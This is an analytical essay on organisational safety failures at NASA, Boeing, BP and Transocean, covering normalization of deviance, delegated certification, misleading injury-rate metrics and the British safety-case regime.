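The Rogers Commission heard many hours of testimony before noticing that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference before Challenger's launch, and they were not on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director whose department developed the shuttle hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on shuttle safety, and another spent a tenth.

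NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 and then cut safety posts, apparently because it expected routine flights to need less checking. In 1983 it also stopped requiring Marshall and the other project offices to report most flight safety problems to Aldrich's level. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center had proposed this change to streamline the system. Wiley Bunn, who ran quality at Marshall, said after the Challenger accident that his office had all the data on the O-rings, and that the trend would have been obvious to anyone who assembled it properly.

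### Whether the managers knowingly gambled

Feynman suggested two possible reasons why managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. They might have exaggerated its safety to keep government money coming, or they might have believed the figure, in which case they had hardly been talking to their engineers. Writers have argued over these two explanations ever since. Early books often treated the Challenger launch as almost a crime, according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall Space Flight Center. The book also questions whether the commission blamed too much on poor communication.

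In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people who approved the flights sincerely believed they were safe. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept a departure from a safety rule as normal because no disaster has followed yet. An O-ring came back burned, which the design did not allow for, and engineers studied it and found a reason to tolerate that much damage. After the next flight landed safely, reviewers treated only worse damage as a new problem. Each decision went through the official procedures, and none seemed reckless to the people who made it.

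Vaughan also coined the term "structural secrecy", which she applied to the way warnings about the O-rings lost detail as they passed up to senior managers. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. The version that reached headquarters was one page long and did not mention temperature.

Much of the record was open, whereas a deliberate gamble would probably have left signs of concealment and broken rules. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion and said that it was safe to keep flying. Boisjoly himself had been willing to fly at temperatures the shuttle had already experienced. Hardy gave Thiokol a veto over the launch, which a manager determined to gamble would be unlikely to do. The managers also stood to lose far more from an explosion than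 they could gain by launching a day earlier.

Some of the evidence points the other way. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem and that the review record for Challenger's flight included it, but the commission found no mention of it there. The call to Aldrich about parachutes is hard to excuse, even if Mulloy sincerely thought the O-ring question was closed. The commission also concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned in 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor.

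Vaughan's theory explains the four years before the accident very well, but it explains the last night less completely, because by then the engineers had said plainly that this launch was outside anything they had accepted before. Production pressure and an angry customer better explain why Thiokol changed its mind, and they could have done so without anyone expecting an explosion. The House Committee on Science and Technology's own 1986 inquiry put more weight on years of poor technical decisions than on poor communication. That is a fair correction, since Mulloy and his colleagues had most of the facts about the rings and misjudged them.

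### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

NASA's safety problems continued after the managers involved had left, which suggests that a few reckless people were not the whole cause. NASA followed the Rogers Commission's advice and created a headquarters safety office under its own associate administrator. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the associate administrator handled policy, advice, coordination and budgets, but did not run safety work as the commission had intended. The safety organisations that supported the shuttle got most of their funding from the shuttle programme, which weakened them as independent advisers. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer" of a problem, but the board concluded that this was not true in practice.

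Insulating foam had been falling off the shuttle's external fuel tank for years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue. In October 2002 a piece hit a booster, and NASA launched the next shuttle without finding out why the foam had come loose. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for Columbia's flight, called the reasoning behind that launch "lousy" in an email while Columbia was in orbit.

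A large piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers spotted the impact on film the next day. They had no clear view of the damage, so they estimated it with a program called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. Crater predicted that the foam could have broken through the wing's heat protection. The engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage, but they still wanted pictures of the wing.

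The Defense Department had classified equipment that could photograph a shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests from staff for images. According to a NASA case study (2011), Bob Page, who led the film analysts, made the first request to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who had a Top Secret clearance and knew the procedure. Hale phoned the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment but stopped on Ham's orders. The other requests came from a contractor's manager and from Rodney Rocha, who co-led the team assessing the damage. Rocha emailed his through the engineering department instead of the shuttle programme, so managers thought the images were something the engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

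*Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (Harwood, 2003) reports that Ham said she had never received a formal request for images. CBS News reported that she had asked at a meeting who wanted them and nobody had answered, and that Rocha later regretted not speaking up. Her account may well be true, but she could have asked why people wanted the images before she cancelled them. Rocha's team thought the refusal was a reply to its own request, but it was partly a reply to Page's. The engineers now had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged before they could get photographs, and they needed the photographs to show it. Thiokol's engineers had been in much the same position in 1986.

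This time safety staff attended the meetings but said little. When the top safety representative at headquarters was asked about taking pictures, he deferred to the programme's managers. Two weeks into the flight, the Defense Department was still offering to help, but NASA accepted only on condition that the work did not interfere with anything else, and no pictures were taken. NASA engineers later concluded, in an analysis for the board, that the shuttle Atlantis might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

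The board described the foam strikes as "normalized", in Vaughan's sense. According to NASA (2006), a volume that includes a paper by Vaughan, the board gave organisational causes more weight than the Rogers Commission had, partly because she urged it to. Its agreement with her is therefore not independent support for her theory. The events themselves are better support, because they involved different managers and a different part of the shuttle from the Challenger accident.

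### An authority outside the programme

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Mulloy could impose a launch constraint and then waive it himself. Under this plan, he would have had to persuade an engineer who had nothing to lose if the launch slipped. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for Flight International. The board cited the Navy's submarine programme as a model.

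NASA acknowledged in an internal review that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". It opened a centre in Virginia whose engineers could investigate problems in any programme. By early 2005 the chief engineer had given selected specialists, whose pay did not come from the shuttle programme, the power to approve or refuse waivers in their fields. Discovery flew that July, after an outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 pre-flight recommendations, according to BTW Media. Discovery's tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle, and NASA grounded the shuttles for a year.

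In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA moved the technical authority to the directors of its field centres. NASA still pays the engineers who exercise this authority with money from outside the programmes they check, and they can take a disagreement as far as the administrator. But the centres depend on those programmes for much of their work, so a director has more reason to please a programme's managers than a separate body at headquarters would.

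The arrangement was tested that June, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery. Foam could still come off one part of the redesigned tank, and they wanted NASA to fix it first. Griffin decided to launch, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision without withdrawing their objections, and Discovery landed safely in July. In 1986 the engineers' objection had never reached Moore or Aldrich, whereas Griffin heard this one directly and discussed it in public. Scolese and O'Connor still did not have stop authority, but they could make the administrator make the decision himself, knowing that they disagreed.

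## Boeing's 737 MAX: a regulator's checks done by the manufacturer's staff

At NASA, the administrator who wanted a launch could also approve it, whereas an American aircraft manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, but Boeing's own employees had done most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Within about two years, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

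### Why Boeing kept the old aircraft

In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, which dates from 1967, and that Boeing would probably build a new small aircraft instead. But Airbus had just launched the A320neo, with engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and fitting new engines about $3 billion, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

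Keeping the old design also saved airlines money, provided that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing made this a design objective. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 on firm order and options on another 191, so that requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract alone. In 2013 managers turned down an engineer's request for a computer-based check on the airspeed readings, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

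The new engines were larger and sat differently on the wing, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim.

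### How MCAS gained power

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp manoeuvres at high speed. To activate, the software needed readings of both the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) and the force of the manoeuvre. Flight tests then revealed a handling problem at low speed. In March 2016 the two leaders of the MAX programme approved a version that also worked at low speed, where it could move the stabiliser about four times as far. Slow flight doesn't produce strong manoeuvring forces, so Boeing dropped the force requirement. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

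Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the more powerful version of MCAS failed, even though one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, and had called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 others asked about faulty readings and repeated activation, but colleagues reassured them all.

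Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told investigators that he had approved the redesign without knowing about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the ten-second test. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, although he did not formally supervise any of them ("none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me"), an arrangement that illustrates the problem of many hands.

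Hours after the redesign won approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that the software had become more powerful. The FAA's own test pilots did know, because the change affected their test flights, but they did not tell the office that dealt with training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request. Either way, structural secrecy inside the FAA kept what the test pilots knew from reaching the officials who approved the request.

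### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

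Boeing and the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

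Boeing and the FAA at first put much of the blame on the pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, a repair shop had supplied it with a bad sensor, and the flight on 28 October showed that a crew could recover. But that crew had an extra pilot, and Boeing had never told any of the pilots that MCAS existed. Designers are supposed to plan for sensors that fail and pilots who react slowly. Boeing later connected MCAS to both sensors, stopped it from activating repeatedly and recommended simulator training, effectively accepting most of the criticism of the design.

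### Whom the representatives worked for

Under delegated certification, a company's own employees carry out checks on behalf of the regulator, similar to how AI companies now assess their own models. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, called authorised representatives, who could determine on the FAA's behalf that a design complied with its rules. The FAA was supposed to check safety-critical and novel items itself and review the rest according to risk.

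Boeing paid and supervised the representatives, and under a system the FAA fully introduced in 2009, it also appointed them. Before that, the FAA had chosen individual engineers for the role, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. The FAA had far fewer phone calls to handle, but worried engineers lost an easy way to reach the regulator.

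The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, about two dozen of them engineers. For each of those engineers, Boeing had more than 60 employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It also delegated the work on MCAS, which neither Boeing nor the FAA had classed as safety-critical.

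At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another agreed in 2017 to leave a cockpit alert broken until 2020. The alert, meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. In most of these cases, staying silent broke no rule, because representatives had no general duty to pass on their concerns. An unfinished FAA review of MCAS, begun after the Lion Air crash, concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. If that is right, the rules were inadequate, and enforcing them more strictly would not have been enough.

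### Pressure at Boeing and at the FAA

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure", and a whistleblower later gave Congress the results. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced it, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. More than 520 people took part, roughly a third of the total if Boeing then had about 1,500 representatives. People under pressure may have been more likely to answer, so 39% could be too high for the whole group. But even if nobody else had felt pressure, about 200 people had, which is more than one in eight representatives. When Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he pointed instead to the 97% who understood how to report undue pressure, though many of them may have been afraid to do so.

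FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists about the MAX's rudder cable, which ran where fragments from a bursting engine could cut it. In 1989, engine fragments had disabled the controls of a DC-10, and 112 people died. In 2016, FAA managers offered Boeing a way to satisfy the rule on engine failures without changing the design. At least six of the agency's specialists refused to endorse this approach, and an expert panel and a review board agreed with them. The managers approved the design against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials.

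Another dispute concerned the 787 Dreamliner, whose wings contained copper foil to protect the fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing stopped fitting some of the foil and built about 40 sets of wings that way before the FAA approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the new design. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did not link either decision to an accident. An earlier case is stronger evidence against the managers. While the FAA was certifying the 787, one of its engineers proposed enclosing the lithium batteries in a steel container. According to a former colleague, managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided against it. Two battery incidents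 grounded the 787 in January 2013, and the FAA then required a steel container.

### Where the blame fell

Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX. They accused him in 2021 of defrauding Boeing's airline customers by hiding the more powerful MCAS from the FAA officials who set training requirements. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and said that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Forkner had not designed MCAS or approved the redesign, so a conviction would have left the main engineering decisions unexamined.

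Boeing's board dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019 and replaced him with one of its own members, David Calhoun. In February 2019, Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, had written to every director, including Calhoun, about tired workers, late parts and mistakes on the production line. He had asked Boeing to pause production the previous summer. Pierson said none of the directors replied. Nobody has shown that factory errors caused either crash, but the board received his detailed safety warning less than three weeks before the second crash.

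In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but deferred the charge for three years in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. They said that senior management had not facilitated the deception. In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal that December, partly over how the government would choose an independent monitor. The government then agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable. Families of the victims asked an appeals court to overturn his decision.

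The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, about fifty times what it stood to lose on the Southwest contract. Boeing could and did pay, so Shavell's argument about companies that can't cover the damage they cause explains little here. Its leaders seem to have thought a disaster very unlikely, while they dealt with delivery dates and training costs every day. The programme's managers even kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

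### A new law and a missing set of bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each representative a manufacturer selects, though the law left them on the company's payroll. The law also bars managers from interfering with the representatives, protects their contact with the FAA, and requires manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS.

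Boeing had already reorganised in 2019, when its board created its first aerospace safety committee and the company set up a new safety organisation. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some versions have an emergency exit. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and it was put back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers,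 and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

This accident complicates the argument against delegation. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, so a government inspector had given final approval to the aircraft that lost its door plug. Neither a Boeing nor an FAA inspector could easily have found bolts missing behind a cabin wall during a final inspection.

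Seven weeks later the FAA published the findings of an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 law. The panel had begun work before the accident and drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who checked aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Boeing had changed who managed the representatives, which made interference harder, but managers could still punish them through their pay or the order of layoffs, according to the summary *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). Of the panel's 53 recommendations, 44 were for Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation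 Authorizations* (2024).

The panel's worry was justified. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations around the time of the door-plug accident. The FAA alleged that in one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The 2020 law already prohibited this kind of pressure.

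### Giving the checks back

After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. Such a cap directly reduces production pressure, because managers gain less from rushing an aircraft if they can't build more of them. The FAA raised the cap in steps to 47 a month by the summer of 2026. In May 2025 it also gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to certify on the agency's behalf.

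From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates, and the FAA found that their results were similar. In July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for every new MAX and 787 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. Given the missing bolts, that is probably a better use of their time. The weekly comparison was also a sensible test, but Boeing knew it was being watched, and similar results cannot rule out a defect that both sides would miss.

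The July decision covered the final check on each finished aircraft, which is separate from the approval of a design. Boeing's newest design, the MAX 10, won FAA certification in October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Under a 2022 law, these include a further check on the angle-of-attack readings. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line.

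### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. It would need hundreds more engineers with detailed knowledge of Boeing's aircraft, and most people with that knowledge work for Boeing. Regulators in other countries also delegate, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Across the industry, designees often perform over 90% of certification work. Even so, American airlines had only one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018.

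That record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation. It is weaker evidence for Boeing's particular arrangement, because most of the aircraft in service during those years came from designs older than the 2009 system. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under that system, and both were later grounded. The record also excludes the two MAX crashes, because neither airline was American.

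An international team that reviewed the MAX's certification for the FAA wanted the agency more directly involved in safety-critical areas. It also wanted the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf to be able to speak to the agency's engineers without fear of punishment. It did not recommend ending delegation. The FAA's direct involvement matters most for MCAS, because the agency meant to delegate only routine work but relied heavily on Boeing's account of what was routine. Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a small addition to an existing system.

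## Oil and gas: what bonuses and safety statistics measured

Like Boeing's leaders, senior managers at the British oil company BP underestimated the danger of a disaster. Their refinery in Texas City, Texas, looked safe judging by its injury rate, which in July 2004 was the lowest it had ever reported. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

The injury rate mostly reflected personal safety, which covers common accidents such as slips, falls and dropped tools that usually hurt one person. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill everyone nearby. The two need different precautions. Handrails and safety glasses don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking, so a company can improve personal safety while process safety gets worse.

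Oil companies usually calculate the injury rate like this:

rate = 200,000 × recordable cases / hours worked

The result is roughly the number of cases a year for every 100 full-time workers. Any injury that needs more than first aid counts as one case, so a few stitches count as much as a lost arm. Some versions also count a death as one case, but the version BP used at Texas City left deaths out.

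### Texas City's best year

The explosion happened while workers were restarting part of the refinery after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control room display showed about 8 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The tower overflowed into a disposal system from the 1950s, which vented into the open air because nobody had connected it to a flare. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone killed was a contractor working in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent. Managers had known before the restart that three pieces of the tower's equipment, including the level gauge, were faulty.

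BP had taken over the Texas City refinery in its 1999 merger with Amoco, an American company that had been cutting maintenance there for years. BP then told its refineries to reduce their cash costs by 25%. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City's managers reduced their costs by about 23%, partly by cutting inspectors, training courses and fire drills.

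In 2002 a new site director found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which executives in London also saw. The study found more than 80 leaks of oil and gas in two years and raised serious concerns that a major accident could happen. A second study blamed a decade of reduced maintenance. That October BP's head of refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and the refinery cut spending again. In March 2004 a worn pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire. Two more accidents that year killed three workers.

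Late in 2004 the refinery's manager commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 employees. The consultants reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers told them that managers worried too much about seat belts. Executives in London had asked for another 25% budget cut. The manager objected and got less than half of it restored. On 15 March 2005 his staff wrote in a business plan that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later he told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

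These warnings went much further up the company than the ones at General Motors. BP's senior refining executives had seen photographs of the dead workers in October 2004 and the main survey findings in February 2005. A BP vice president told investigators that they had considered stepping in but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. The statistic therefore gave them a reason to disregard the warnings. However, a report to BP's group chief executive praised refining's progress on safety in 2004 and left out Texas City's three accidents and three deaths.

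The refinery's bonus scheme gave cost a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the injury rate, so the three deaths did not count against anyone's bonus, and BP raised the payouts. Until 2003 the formula had also included how promptly the refinery completed repairs and other actions from process safety reviews. It completed 95% of them on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager noted that the decline had followed the change to the formula. Tight budgets probably contributed, so the bonus may explain only part of the decline. Over the same period leaks rose from 399 to 607 a year.

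Managers in London had some reason to think that the Texas City refinery was wasteful. Industry comparisons showed that it spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and its maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004. But much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, which would be expected at a neglected refinery.

BP also appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, which concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable process safety at all five of its American refineries, as Izundu reported. The panel warned that years without an explosion breed complacency ("People can forget to be afraid") and did not believe that BP was the only company with the problem (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The federal workplace safety regulator had made a similar mistake by concentrating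 its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

Other plants had good injury records before disasters. Workers at a Phillips chemical plant had gone several million hours without a serious injury before an explosion killed 23 people there in 1989, and Tesoro's refinery in Washington state won a national safety award a few weeks before seven workers died there in 2010. These examples show that a low injury rate is poor evidence that a plant won't explode, but not that low rates make explosions more likely, since investigators chose the examples because of the explosions.

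### Three companies and one well

BP said in January 2007 that it had already begun to act on the panel's advice (Processing Magazine, *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*, 2007). It developed a stronger system for managing major risks, but had not properly applied it to the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico by 20 April 2010. That night, oil and gas burst out of the well and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. More than four million barrels of oil escaped into the sea.

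Three companies shared the work. BP held the lease, designed the well and had two supervisors on the rig. Transocean owned the rig and employed its drilling crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement that was supposed to seal the well. During drilling, a column of heavy mud holds down the oil and gas. Before the rig could leave, the crew had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, which left the cement at the bottom as the main barrier. They checked the cement by lowering the pressure in the well and watching for any flow. The readings were odd, but the crew and BP's supervisors decided the cement had passed.

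Each company knew something that would have helped the people reading that test. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reports that many BP and Halliburton employees knew the cement job was difficult but for the most part did not tell the rig crew. Halliburton apparently pumped the cement before it had a test result showing the mixture was stable, and BP does not seem to have insisted on one. Transocean had come close to a blowout in the North Sea four months earlier, when a barrier that had passed the same kind of test gave way. It prepared a presentation on the lessons, but neither this nor a later advisory reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

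The commission listed nine decisions that raised the risk at Macondo, and found a safer alternative to each. Seven saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. BP's staff on shore made six of the nine decisions without the other companies. One decision concerned centralizers, devices that hold a well's steel lining in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. A Halliburton engineer calculated that BP needed more than the six it had, and BP flew out another 15. BP used only six after John Guide, who led its team for the well, objected that the additional centralizers were the wrong design, might come off in the well and would take ten hours to install.

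Guide's objection was partly technical, and the commission could not say whether anybody had knowingly accepted more danger to save money. It complained that nobody had formally compared the risks of the alternatives. The list is also one-sided, because it omits decisions in which BP's engineers recognised a hazard and gave something up to avoid it. Earlier that month, for example, BP had stopped drilling about 1,800 feet short of its target because it judged that going deeper might fracture the rock. The later decisions were rushed in the final days, and no BP procedure required anyone to examine their combined effect.

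### Transocean's safety bonus

BP's managers in the Gulf still had targets much like those at Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that their personal goals included injury rates and cost savings but no targets for continually improving process safety. BP now counted leaks and fires in the region, an improvement on 2005. But its 2009 figures left out "kicks", surges of oil or gas into a well that can lead to a blowout, and the entries for overdue inspections were blank. When the Macondo well blew out, visiting executives were on board to help celebrate the rig's excellent injury record.

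About eight months before the blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that the company's supposed early warning measures "have nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". One of these measures was based on cards on which every crew member had to report a safe or unsafe act each day. Some hesitated to fill them in because a bad report could get a colleague into trouble. Crew members also said that safety meetings dealt with the number of cards rather than what was on them.

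Under Transocean's 2009 plan, safety determined 20% of an executive's bonus and financial results 70%. The safety score combined the injury rate, the potential severity of incidents and the number of dangerous dropped objects. For 2010, the year of the blowout, the formula set the safety payout at 115% of its target. The board's pay committee reduced this to 67.4% by setting the injury-rate component to zero because of the deaths. If safety still had a weight of 20%, this reduced each executive's total bonus by less than a tenth of its target.

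In its statement to shareholders, Transocean acknowledged "the tragic loss of life in the Gulf of Mexico" but called 2010 its best year ever for safety by these measures. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called this "the corporate public relations blunder of the year". Transocean apologised, and the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the 11 dead. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, asked Transocean to justify its safety claim more fully.

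The arithmetic may well have been right. In a company whose staff work 40 million hours a year, 11 deaths add 0.055 to the injury rate, and 11 fewer minor injuries elsewhere offset that increase. Transocean's rate was 0.74 in 2010, compared with 0.85 for the first part of 2009. A blowout can barely affect the rate, so paying people to lower it gives them almost no reason to prevent a blowout.

The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, had just published a standard for measuring process safety, which the Chemical Safety Board had asked for after Texas City. The standard sorts events into four tiers: leaks with the most serious consequences, smaller leaks, activations of safety devices, and routine work such as inspections and training. The lower tiers contain many more events, so managers can see a trend before anybody dies. They are also harder to compare between companies and easier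 to underreport, especially if a bonus depends on them. Microsoft has since tied part of its executives' pay to security and faces the same difficulty there.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Britain had already tried a remedy that did not depend on choosing the right statistic. On 6 July 1988, fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental, and killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. That day, workers had taken a safety valve off a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another pump failed. Gas leaked and exploded. Managers on two connected platforms were slow to stop production, so oil kept flowing towards the fire.

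Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. Until then, inspectors from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, had checked platforms against detailed government rules. Cullen recommended handing offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. He also wanted every operator to produce a safety case, a documented argument that its system was acceptably safe, before proceeding. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. From November 1995, no installation could operate in British waters unless the HSE had accepted its safety case.

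The operator has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and that its management system, including independent audits, can control them. It must also show that the crew could shelter from a fire and escape. It has to reduce the risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the notation used earlier for Shavell's argument, the operator may skip a precaution only if its cost, c, is far larger than d × L, where L is the harm to people. This test does not depend on A, the amount that a court could make the company pay.

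HSE specialists judge the safety case, since 2015 jointly with the government's environmental regulator for offshore oil and gas. They "accept" a case rather than approve it, so responsibility stays with the operator, which must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. Cullen thought the case's first purpose was for the company to satisfy itself that its operations were safe. The approach resembles delegated certification in that the company does most of the analysis, but government employees make the final judgement, and the operator can't start until they have made it.

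American offshore rules after Macondo required companies to investigate incidents and correct the problems they found, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out that a company could comply without showing that it had reduced risk to any particular level.

The HSE has counted offshore leaks of oil and gas since late 1992. Serious leaks fell from well over 100 a year in the late 1990s to 61 in 2008–09. They rose to 85 the following year, and the industry then set out to halve its leaks within three years and nearly did. But in 2018 the HSE warned operators that several recent leaks had come very close to causing a disaster.

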